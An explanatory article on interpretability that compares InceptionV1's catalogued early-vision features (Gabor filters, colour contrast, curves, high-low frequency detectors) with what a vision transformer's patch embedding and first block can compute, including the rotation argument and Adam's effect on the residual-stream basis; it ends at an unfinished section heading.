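# Early-vision features in the patch embeddings and first layers of vision transformers

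## What are early-vision features, and which ones did InceptionV1 have?

Early-vision features are the simple visual properties that the first layers of an image-recognition network respond to, such as an edge at a particular angle, a change from green to purple, a short curve, or a border between fine texture and blur. Later layers depend almost entirely on these features. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' heads combines responses to fur, eyes and snouts, which are themselves built from responses to edges, curves and colours.

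The fullest inventory of such features covers InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network has around 10,000 neurons, according to the online journal Distill, where a team around Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, set out in 2020 to understand them one at a time. The team started with the five layers nearest the pixels and sorted their 1,056 neurons into families.

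InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, the type that dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. A vision transformer (ViT), a type that dates from late 2020, instead cuts the image into separate square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector with one linear map, and then treats the patches as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Nothing in the ViT design guarantees edge or curve detectors, but InceptionV1 also learned most of its own by training on photographs, so its catalogue of features is a natural checklist for anyone studying the first layers of a transformer.

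### How the two kinds of network compute

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across that image. At every stop it multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products:

$$y_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{u,v,k} W_c(u,v,k)\; x(si+u,\; sj+v,\; k)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $k$ runs over its channels (three for an image), $u$ and $v$ run over the positions inside the filter $W_c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $s$ is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Visualizing Weights*, an article from the same Distill series, gives the shape of one neuron's weights as width × height × input channels, which in InceptionV1's first layer is 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The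 stride is 2, so neighbouring windows share five of their seven columns, and an edge that is badly placed for the filter in one window is better placed in the next.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a convolutional network, people usually count each filter as one neuron, although it gives a separate value at every position in the image. The total of 1,056 neurons uses this convention. The terms for larger units come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A feature is a number that the network computes from its input. In practice, it is a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), and often just a single neuron. A circuit is a few features and the weights between them. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect slight variations of the same thing, such as one curve in ten orientations.

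In a vision transformer (ViT), a token is the vector that represents one image patch. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes how well each token matches every other, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives each token a weighted average of information from the others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately, with a linear map to a wider layer, a nonlinear function on each coordinate, and a linear map back. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In most ViTs, each token passes through LayerNorm before attention and again before the MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

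ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes individual neurons special directions in a layer's activation space. Researchers call this a privileged basis. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP also has one, but the residual stream largely doesn't, because one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get nearly the same network. A colour-contrast feature might therefore be a clean direction in the residual stream without showing up in any single coordinate, so a search of individual coordinates could miss it.

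### Features that do not line up with neurons

Even in InceptionV1, which uses ReLUs, neurons and features don't match perfectly. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a subtle common property because the images that excite the neuron most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. They call such a neuron polysemantic, and they traced how some of these neurons arise. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads its signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They suspect that this packing, called superposition, saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear together.

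A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing it. The SAE is a small second model that takes a layer's activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version with a TopK step the equations are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scores every dictionary entry against the input, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and represents one direction in activation space, $z_i$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. With 2,000 dictionary entries and $k = 20$, the model must approximate every activation vector as a weighted sum of at most 20 directions,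 plus $b$. The hope is that directions that reconstruct the activations well will correspond to things people can name.

An older method replaces the TopK step with a penalty on the sum of the $z_i$ in the training loss. Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders with this kind of penalty on InceptionV1's five early layers. The dictionaries were twice the size of the layer for conv2d0, four times for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times for the next two layers. At least some neurons that nobody had managed to interpret contributed to interpretable features, so a neuron-by-neuron catalogue can miss features even in the layers where it works best. However, an SAE direction is only a candidate feature and needs the same checks as a neuron.

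### The Gabor filter

The most familiar early-vision feature has an exact formula. A Gabor filter is a wave of light and dark stripes that fades out in all directions from the centre:

$$g(x,y) = \sin\!\big(2\pi y'/\lambda + \varphi\big)\cdot \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x'/\sigma_x)^2 + (y'/\sigma_y)^2\big]\Big)$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The exponential is the fading window, a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the sine is the wave. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next, so a small $\lambda$ suits fine detail. The angle $\theta$ rotates the whole pattern, and the widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far it extends along the stripes and across them. The phase $\varphi$ slides the stripes under the window, which changes what the filter detects. At $\varphi = 0$, one side of the centre is light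 and the other dark, so the filter detects edges. At a quarter cycle, a light stripe sits in the middle with dark stripes on either side, so it detects thin lines. At half a cycle, every weight has the opposite sign from its sign at $\varphi = 0$.

*Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (2014), which models learning in the brain's visual system, defines its unrotated, zero-phase Gabor filter on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, with $\lambda = 6$, $\sigma_x = 1.8$ and $\sigma_y = 1.2$. One full cycle, a light band beside a dark one, fits in the grid. A coarser set of filters doubles all of these numbers. Each set comes in four orientations and two polarities, light-dark and dark-light, so the model has eight values at every position. The model uses hand-chosen Gabors as a stand-in for the first stages of mammalian vision, whereas InceptionV1 learned similar filters through training.

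### The catalogue, layer by layer

The table lists the five layers in order, with the families most relevant to a comparison with transformers. The neuron counts come from the published architecture and total 1,056.

| Layer | Operation | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | Gabor filters (28 neurons, 44%), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 convolution | 64 | complex Gabors, low-frequency patterns, colour contrast |
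| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 convolution | 192 | lines (about 25%), tiny curves, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | parallel branches with different filter sizes | 256 | curves, high-low frequency detectors (15 neurons, 6%), black-and-white detectors |
| mixed3b | parallel branches with different filter sizes | 480 | object boundaries, larger curves, circles, early head detectors |

Gabor filters and colour-contrast units together make up 85 per cent of conv2d0, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item on the catalogue. Gabor filters alone make up 44 per cent, so colour contrast must account for roughly 41. A colour-contrast unit responds when one side of its window has one hue and the other side has a nearly opposite hue, so these units vary in both hue and orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that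 the two interact, since swapping the hues of a detector for green on the left and purple on the right has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees.

Olah's team calls InceptionV1's first-layer filters "messy". They resemble Gabors and colour contrasts, but have blotches and irregularities that later networks lack. The team guesses that the training signal reached the first layer poorly, because InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and other methods that made deep networks easier to train. A later re-implementation, TF-Slim, includes batch normalisation and has visibly cleaner first-layer filters, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it. Comparing filters by eye can mislead, because their tidiness can depend as much on how the network was trained as on its architecture.

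Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to recover these two families without sorting neurons by hand. They ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1, took one activation vector from a random position in each, and applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits the variation in a data set into separate sources. Then they generated images for a series of points along each component and noted what changed. They first tested the method on an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters, and it found the three properties they had varied: frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis, a more common method, missed angle, and two other methods found nothing. On conv2d0 and conv2d1, 16 independent components included all the properties they expected from the catalogue: the three Gabor properties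 plus green/purple, orange/blue, green/red and blue/red contrasts.

This support is helpful but not fully independent. Dey and colleagues took their expectations from the catalogue and judged the generated images by eye, and they mention the danger of confirmation bias.

### How a complex Gabor arises from opposite pairs

The Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Having both filters is useful in the next layer, conv2d1.

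Suppose a filter gives the value $a$ at some point in the image, before ReLU and ignoring the constant $b_c$. Its partner, with every weight reversed, gives $-a$ at the same point. A light-to-dark edge might produce $a = 3$; after ReLU the first neuron has 3 and the partner 0. Reverse the edge and $a = -3$, so the first has 0 and the partner 3. Either neuron alone misses half the cases. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two receives

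$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = |a|$$

and responds equally to both edges.

Making the response nearly independent of position takes a second opposite pair of filters. When a striped pattern of the filter's own wavelength $\lambda$ shifts sideways by a distance $d$, the response of a single Gabor is $a = R\cos(2\pi d/\lambda)$, where $R$ is its maximum. The first opposite pair turns this into $R\,|\cos(2\pi d/\lambda)|$, which still drops to zero after a shift of a quarter wavelength. The second pair, whose phase differs by a quarter cycle, adds $R\,|\sin(2\pi d/\lambda)|$, so the total of the four stays between $R$ and about $1.41R$ wherever the stripes lie.

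A complex Gabor neuron responds to an edge of a given orientation even if the edge shifts slightly or its light and dark sides swap. The name echoes the "complex cells" of the visual cortex, which behave similarly. The four-filter version above is an idealisation. The actual neurons in conv2d1 combine several Gabors of similar orientation with unequal weights, and pooling between the layers blurs position a little more. Conv2d1 is a 1 × 1 convolution, with a single weight between each input channel and each output channel, so its weights cannot combine neighbouring positions. The tolerance they add has to come from mixing filters with different phases and signs. A transformer's MLP also acts on one position at a time, since it processes each token separately, so it could in principle implement the same circuit.

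The rest of conv2d1 consists of less selective Gabor-like units, colour-contrast units that tolerate more variation than those in the previous layer, and units that respond to low-frequency patterns, hatched textures, single colours, or mixtures of colours.

### From lines to object boundaries

In conv2d2 the network combines neighbouring positions again, and neurons begin to detect simple shapes. About a quarter of the neurons are line detectors, which respond more to a single longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects a very small circle. In the images that most excite the curve units, each curve is a chain of short Gabor segments at gradually turning angles, which shows how these units are built. The shape detectors are still crude and fire moderately for incomplete versions of their feature. A straight-edge detector,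 for example, also responds somewhat to a small curve that touches the edge's line. Much of the rest of the layer detects textures and colours, including units for one colour in the centre and its opposite around it, and a handful of units that respond to different textures on the two sides.

The variety of features grows sharply in mixed3a. True curve detectors appear, along with small circle and triangle detectors, although later layers seem to use the triangle units mostly as general detectors of several edges at once. From this layer on, many colour units compare colour with the absence of colour, whereas earlier ones compare a hue with its opposite. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour units. It therefore applies a NOT to a long OR, and is active unless some colour is present.

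InceptionV1 also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth content on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in mixed3a, each with its own orientation. They typically respond to a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, but a watermark's text on a plain area can also trigger them. Nobody had been looking for these detectors. Because hardly anyone would have predicted them, they are a better test than edges of whether networks converge on the same features.

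The word "early" starts to fit less well by mixed3b. This layer has object-boundary detectors, which combine several signs that one thing ends and another begins: an edge, a change of colour, or a change from sharp to smooth. They mostly respond the same way regardless of which side has which property. Curve detectors here respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, and other units combine curves into circles, spirals and S-shapes. Some units respond to parting fur, probably because ImageNet has so many dogs, and some to small heads. Many others have no simple description because they respond to particular animal parts but also to many other things.

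Olah's team considers these families, which people drew up by hand, provisional. It suspects that some are "real", but it regards many others as conveniences or has little confidence in them. A few neurons got whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of attention. The team also left open whether the families reflect real clusters of features or are just a useful way for humans to group them. Failing to find, say, the "hatch" family in a transformer would therefore mean little, and much less than failing to find Gabors or curves.

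### The claim that the same families recur

The catalogue of features in InceptionV1, a network from 2014, is of wider interest because other networks may learn similar ones. Olah and colleagues call this claim universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They describe the claim as speculative and their evidence for it as "anecdotal". They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and a few low-level features in networks trained on scenes from Places365 instead of ImageNet.

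Later articles in the series added to the list. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, each time between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. For the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They acknowledge that its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those of InceptionV1.

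Those networks differ in depth, width and wiring, but all are convolutional: they slide small overlapping filters across the image. Finding early-vision features in them therefore doesn't show whether photographs lead any network that learns to classify them to develop these features, or whether sliding filters favour the features and a network without such filters would classify photographs some other way. A vision transformer can help distinguish between these explanations.

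Olah and colleagues note that a fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron has its own weight for every pixel, also learns Gabor filters when trained on a visual task. It has to learn them separately at different positions because it doesn't share weights between positions. A ViT's first layer is partway between a convolutional layer and a fully connected one, because it applies the same weights to every patch but has a separate weight for each pixel within a patch. We would therefore expect it to learn Gabors too, with copies at several positions within the patch.

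### What would count as finding a family

*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that the neurons called curve detectors really detect curves. The arguments fall into three grades of evidence: appearance, measured response and traced circuit.

The easiest way to identify a feature is by its appearance. First-layer weights act directly on pixels, so displaying them as a small picture shows nearly the whole computation. Fitting the Gabor formula to the weights and reporting the error is better still, because it replaces visual judgment with a measurement. Deeper units need feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. One can also collect the photographs that activate the unit most.

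Optimised images can mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how plain optimisation tends to produce high-frequency noise, so researchers have to add constraints, and strong constraints make it unclear how much of the image comes from the network. An image may also show only one of several things to which a unit responds. One unit's image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied images showed that it responded to fur texture in general, and even to a spoon of the right colour and texture. Images optimised for random combinations of neurons often look meaningful too, though less often than those for single neurons. Attractive images from a transformer's second block therefore justify little more than further investigation.

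A measured response requires stimuli that the experimenter controls. The experimenter draws artificial curves, varies their orientation, curvature and background, and records the activation each time. The result is a tuning curve, a standard tool of neuroscience. *Curve Detectors* treats curves as a good test case partly because artificial ones are simple to generate. This grade of evidence is stronger because the test can show that a label is wrong. If the supposed curve detector fires just as strongly for straight lines or sharp corners, the label should be dropped. The test can also establish that the unit belongs to a family. As the experimenter rotates an image that excites one detector, that detector's activation should fall while its neighbour's rises, until the set has covered all 360 degrees.

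A matching label or a high correlation is not enough to establish which feature a neuron detects. An automatic labelling method linked one mixed3b neuron most closely to cats, but on inspection the neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left. Olah and colleagues raise the same worry about comparisons between networks, where a fur-texture detector in one could correlate strongly with a dog-body detector in another, which is a different feature.

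Tracing a circuit means reading from the weights how a unit gets its response. For a curve detector, the weights from earlier, smaller curve detectors should be positive along the arc and negative for curves that bend the opposite way. Later units that use the curve detector should detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. The most demanding test is to set all the weights by hand according to the supposed algorithm and check that the artificial detector behaves like the learned one. Olah and colleagues stress that such a claim is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

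InceptionV1 is well suited to circuit tracing because the weights between two layers are fixed grids that can be printed and inspected. In a transformer, information passes between patches through attention, and the attention weights change with every image, so there is no single grid to print. Anyone tracing a circuit also has to explain how the attention pattern arises.

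## What does a vision transformer's first layer compute, and how does it differ from a convolution?

A ViT's first layer, unlike its attention, has fixed weights that one can print and inspect much like those of a convolution. This layer, the patch embedding, comes before any attention and is a single linear map. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design. Their model ViT-B/16 ("B" for base, 16 for the width of a patch) cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. Listing those numbers in a fixed order gives a vector $x_n$ for patch $n$, and the patch embedding turns this vector into a token:

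$$z_n = E\,x_n + b + p_n$$

The matrix $E$ has one row per output channel. Each row holds 768 weights, one for each number in the patch, and can be reshaped into a 16 × 16 colour image called a patch filter. The vector $b$ is the same for all patches, while the position vector $p_n$ varies with the patch but not with the image. Training sets all three. Dosovitskiy and colleagues omit $b$ from their formula, which makes no difference because adding $b$ to every position vector produces the same tokens.

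Attention treats the tokens as an unordered set, so without the position vectors $p_n$ the network could not tell whether a patch came from the top left or the bottom right of the image. At the start of training, these vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, the network must learn which patches are neighbours, whereas a convolution has this neighbourhood structure built into every layer.

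### The same layer written as a convolution

Suppose patch $n$ sits in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, counting from zero. Its top left pixel is then at $(16i, 16j)$, and channel $c$ of its token is

$$z_c(i,j) = b_c + p_c(i,j) + \sum_{u=0}^{15}\sum_{v=0}^{15}\sum_{k=1}^{3} E_c(u,v,k)\; x(16i+u,\; 16j+v,\; k)$$

Apart from the position term, this is the convolution formula with stride $s = 16$, a filter 16 pixels wide, and no ReLU. A patch embedding is therefore a convolution whose stride equals its filter size, so the regions the filter covers don't overlap.

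Programmers usually implement the patch embedding as a convolution. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a stride-16 convolution with a 16 × 16 kernel, and says that such a large kernel and stride go against normal practice in convolutional networks. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this design made ViTs hard to train, and tested the idea by replacing the layer.

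InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, is a more typical convolution:

| | conv2d0 in InceptionV1 | Patch embedding in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter size | 7 × 7 × 3 | 16 × 16 × 3 |
| Stride | 2 | 16 |
| Channels | 64 | 768 |
| Output grid | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 |
| Weights, without constants | 9,408 | 589,824 |
| Numbers in the output | 802,816 | 150,528 |
| Multiplications per image | about 118 million | about 116 million |
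| Windows that contain a given pixel | 9 to 16 | 1 |
| Nonlinearity | ReLU | none |

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, gives the filter size, stride, channels and output grid for conv2d0. It lists only 2.7 thousand parameters for the layer, but 64 full filters with 147 weights each have 9,408.

The patch embedding has 63 times as many weights as conv2d0, yet the two layers do almost the same amount of arithmetic, because the patch embedding applies its larger, more numerous filters at far fewer positions. In conv2d0, an average pixel lies in about 12 windows and the layer applies 64 filters to each, so each of the pixel's colour values is used in about 784 multiplications. In the patch embedding, the pixel lies in one window and the layer applies 768 filters to it, so each colour value is used in 768 multiplications.

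### What the projection can keep

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, which is exactly how many ViT-B/16's patch embedding produces (leaving aside one extra token that the model adds for classification). This follows from the sizes: a patch has 768 numbers and the chosen width is also 768, so $E$ is a square matrix. If no row is a combination of the others, $E$ has an inverse, and one could recover every pixel from the tokens:

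$$x_n = E^{-1}(z_n - b - p_n)$$

At width 384, common in smaller ViTs, the layer produces 75,264 numbers, half as many as the image has. For each patch, $E$ then maps at least 384 independent pixel patterns to zero, and adding any of them to the patch doesn't affect the rest of the network. At width 1,024, used in ViT-L/16, the output has 200,704 numbers, but it can't contain more information than the image because the tokens for all possible patches lie in a 768-dimensional slice of the 1,024-dimensional space.

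Square shape alone doesn't guarantee that a trained $E$ keeps everything in practice. It may shrink some patterns so much that later layers effectively ignore them. But invertibility has an awkward consequence for anyone looking for edge detectors. Take any set of pixel weights $w$, say a Gabor filter in the top left corner of the patch. Its response is

$$w^\top x_n = (E^{-\top} w)^\top (z_n - b - p_n)$$

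so the Gabor's response is available as a direction in the token, namely $E^{-\top}w$. The same is true of a filter full of random noise. Finding an "edge direction" in these tokens is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about edges, and an untrained, random $E$ would pass the same test. The informative questions are which patterns training has made $E$ amplify, and which directions the first block uses.

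Without a ReLU, there is also no need for opposite pairs of Gabor filters like those in conv2d0. A patch filter that gives $+3$ for one edge gives $-3$ for the reverse, and both values reach the next layer. A second filter with the signs flipped would only repeat this information, and in a square $E$ it would use up a dimension.

### A grating that moves by four pixels

The difference in stride shows up when something in the image moves. For example, the brightness of a pattern of vertical stripes might follow a cosine with a period of 16 pixels. After the pattern shifts right by $d$ pixels, the brightness at column $t$ is $\cos(2\pi(t-d)/16)$.

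In conv2d0, a shift of 4 pixels is two steps of the stride. Write $W(u)$ for the filter's weights along the row and $r(i)$ for its original response at grid position $i$. After the shift, the response is

$$r'(i) = \sum_u W(u)\,x(2i+u-4) = \sum_u W(u)\,x\big(2(i-2)+u\big) = r(i-2)$$

Away from the image's edges, the same filter gives the same value two grid positions further to the right, and ReLU preserves this because it acts on each value separately. A shift of 3 pixels falls between grid positions, so for a pattern this broad the new values are close to a copy but not exact.

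In the patch embedding nothing moves across the grid. The stripes repeat every 16 pixels, so all the patches contain the same picture before the shift, and all contain the same new picture after it. The change appears in the channels instead. Suppose one patch filter is a cosine with a period of 16 pixels and another is the matching sine. Along one row of the patch, their responses are

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{15}\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{16}\cos\tfrac{2\pi(t-d)}{16} = 8\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{16}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=0}^{15}\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{16}\cos\tfrac{2\pi(t-d)}{16} = 8\sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{16}$$

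| Shift $d$ | Cosine filter $C$ | Sine filter $S$ | $C^2 + S^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 pixels | 5.7 | 5.7 | 64 |
| 4 pixels | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 pixels | −8 | 0 | 64 |

After a shift of 4 pixels, a quarter of the period, the whole response has moved from the cosine filter to the sine filter, so the stripes can't be detected from the cosine channel alone.

The sum of squares stays at 64 because $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$. It measures how much of this stripe pattern the patch contains, regardless of where the stripes fall, so it is the patch-sized counterpart of a complex Gabor. A linear layer can't compute this measure, because any weighted sum $w_1C + w_2S$ changes sign when the stripes move by 8 pixels and so can stay constant only if it is always zero.

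The network therefore needs a nonlinearity, and the first ones are in block 1. The block begins with LayerNorm, whose division scales $C$ and $S$ by the same factor. Their ratio doesn't change, so the dependence on $d$ remains. Attention can do more, because it scores each pair of tokens by multiplying linear projections of the two. If those projections extract $C$ and $S$, a token's score with itself can be $C^2 + S^2$. But this score only affects the weights attention uses to average the value vectors.

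The MLP is a more natural place. Its nonlinearity, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $a$ by $\Phi(a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. Two hidden units that receive $a$ and $-a$ add up to

$$\mathrm{GELU}(a) + \mathrm{GELU}(-a) = a\,\big(2\Phi(a)-1\big)$$

For small $a$ this is about $0.8a^2$, and for large $a$ it approaches $|a|$. Four hidden units fed with small multiples of $C$, $-C$, $S$ and $-S$ would therefore give nearly the sum of squares. So the opposite pairs that the patch embedding doesn't need could well appear one step later, in the hidden layer of the first MLP. This shows only that the architecture permits the circuit, not that training produces it.

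### Why a single patch filter need not mean anything

Each patch filter writes to a coordinate of the residual stream, which, unlike conv2d0's output, largely lacks a privileged basis. The consequence is easiest to see with LayerNorm left out. Take any rotation matrix $R$ of the 768-dimensional token space and replace

$$E \to RE, \qquad b \to Rb, \qquad p_n \to Rp_n$$

and do the same to the extra classification token. Every token becomes $Rz$ instead of $z$. Then multiply each later matrix that takes its input from the residual stream by $R^\top$ on the right, and each matrix that adds its output to the stream by $R$ on the left. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

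$$(WR^\top)(Rz) = Wz$$

so attention and the MLP receive exactly what they received before. The network gives the same answer for every image, but all of its patch filters have changed.

Suppose filter 1 is a clean vertical edge and filter 2 is a contrast of green and purple. Rotating these two coordinates by 45 degrees turns them into (edge + colour)/√2 and (colour − edge)/√2. Both new filters look like tinted blends that fit neither family, although the network still uses edges and colours as before. With a random rotation of all 768 coordinates, each original filter contributes to every new one, typically with a weight of around $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, and the new filters may have no recognisable pattern.

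Messy-looking patch filters are therefore weak evidence that a ViT lacks edge features. Because $(RE)^\top(RE) = E^\top E$, the rotation preserves some properties of $E$, such as its right singular vectors, which are pixel patterns, and its singular values, which measure how strongly $E$ amplifies or shrinks each pattern. Comparing these properties across two networks is safer than comparing individual rows of $E$.

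Claims about single filters therefore need care. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) multiplied each pixel of an image by the matching weight of a patch filter and displayed the products as a new image. From such images they concluded that filter 714 responds well to elephants and fishes, and filter 732 to dogs and cats. However, an elephant will remain visible in almost any such image, because each product includes the original pixel value. The channel's value is the sum of the products within one patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and a linear filter of that size can't recognise an elephant. A rotation of the kind described above would also change what filter 714 appears to specialise in without changing what the network does.

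### How far LayerNorm and Adam limit the argument

LayerNorm treats coordinates individually because it has a separate learned scale and shift for each one. But the next step is always a matrix, which can absorb the scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is linear, so one can build it into $E$, the position vectors and every later matrix that writes to the stream. The only remaining step is division by the vector's length (up to a constant), which a rotation doesn't change. The rotation argument therefore applies exactly to a ViT with LayerNorm once it is rewritten this way.

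Some coordinates in trained transformers nevertheless behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter language model and found that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. As a general measure, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, a token's coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

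To find the cause, the team replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the tails were, if anything, heavier. Rotating a whole trained model with this change barely affected its loss, which confirms the rotation argument in practice. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, while the kurtosis in the stream stayed near 3. By elimination, they provisionally concluded that the optimiser, Adam, was the cause.

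Adam updates each weight by a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Its first step is therefore about the same size for every weight. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves them in that proportion, whereas Adam moves both equally, in the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes roughly (2.8, 2.9) and Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates that step is (1.4, 0), so the second weight no longer moves. Adam's path, unlike gradient descent's, therefore depends on the coordinates used to store the weights.

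Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter language model twice on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, although the SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is much stronger evidence that Adam is the cause than ruling out other causes, though it comes from a single small language model.

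*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out which optimisers have this property. Adam's updates respect only reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign, while those of gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo respect all rotations. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that began as the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices, which attention uses to score tokens. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices differed by 56 per cent. The experiment rotated matrices inside attention heads, so it supports the general mechanism but does not test the patch embedding.

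Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs with Adam, so those models may favour single coordinates, though the effect seems to be milder than in language models. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and measured how unevenly activity was spread over the residual stream's coordinates. They used a version of kurtosis that runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to 768, when only one is active. It peaked at around 20, the value that 38 equally active coordinates and 730 inactive ones would give, and then dropped sharply during training. Language models of similar size reached far higher values. The figure is an average over the 12 blocks, so it doesn't isolate the patch embedding. The team also trained a simpler image classifier without attention,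 and there too Adam gave higher values than SGD.

Kurtosis measures how unevenly activity is distributed, and a very active coordinate could still mix several features. A more direct way to check whether individual patch filters are meaningful would be to fit Gabor functions to the rows of a trained $E$, then to the rows of $RE$ for many random rotations $R$. If the trained rows fit clearly better, training has aligned Gabors with coordinates, and images of individual filters are worth studying.

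### What the patch grid should change

The lack of overlap between patches should matter most for edges that fall on patch borders. In an image 224 pixels wide, a sharp vertical edge can lie between any of 223 pairs of neighbouring columns, and 13 of those pairs straddle a patch border. An edge at a border leaves one patch evenly dark and the next evenly light, so neither patch contains an edge for the filters to detect. To detect it, the network has to compare the brightness of two tokens, which it can first do in the attention of block 1. In conv2d0, the windows overlap enough that three successive windows contain both sides of any such edge, except near the image's margins.

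Because the ViT doesn't share weights within a patch, it may need several copies of the same detector at different positions. A 7 × 7 window moving in steps of 2 fits into a patch at 25 positions, so giving each of conv2d0's 64 filters its own channel at every position would take 1,600 channels, and a ViT-B/16 has only 768. If $E$ is invertible, a later linear map could still recover all 1,600 responses, so the channel count only limits how many detectors can have their own channel. Broad patterns that cover the whole patch, such as the sine and cosine above, would probably take fewer channels than many small copies.

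The response to an object may also depend on how it lines up with the grid. If an image moves by exactly 16 pixels, the vectors $Ex_n$ move to the neighbouring patches, where different position vectors are added to them. If it moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column and gains another, and nearly every token changes. InceptionV1 has a milder version of this problem. Its grid in mixed3a is 28 × 28, one position for every 8 pixels, but its overlapping windows reduce the effect. To test for grid dependence in a ViT, one can slide a curve or an edge across the image one pixel at a time and record a unit's activation. A rise and fall that repeats every 16 pixels would point to the grid, especially if the period changed to 14 in a model with 14-pixel patches.

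## Do the learned patch filters look like edge and colour detectors?

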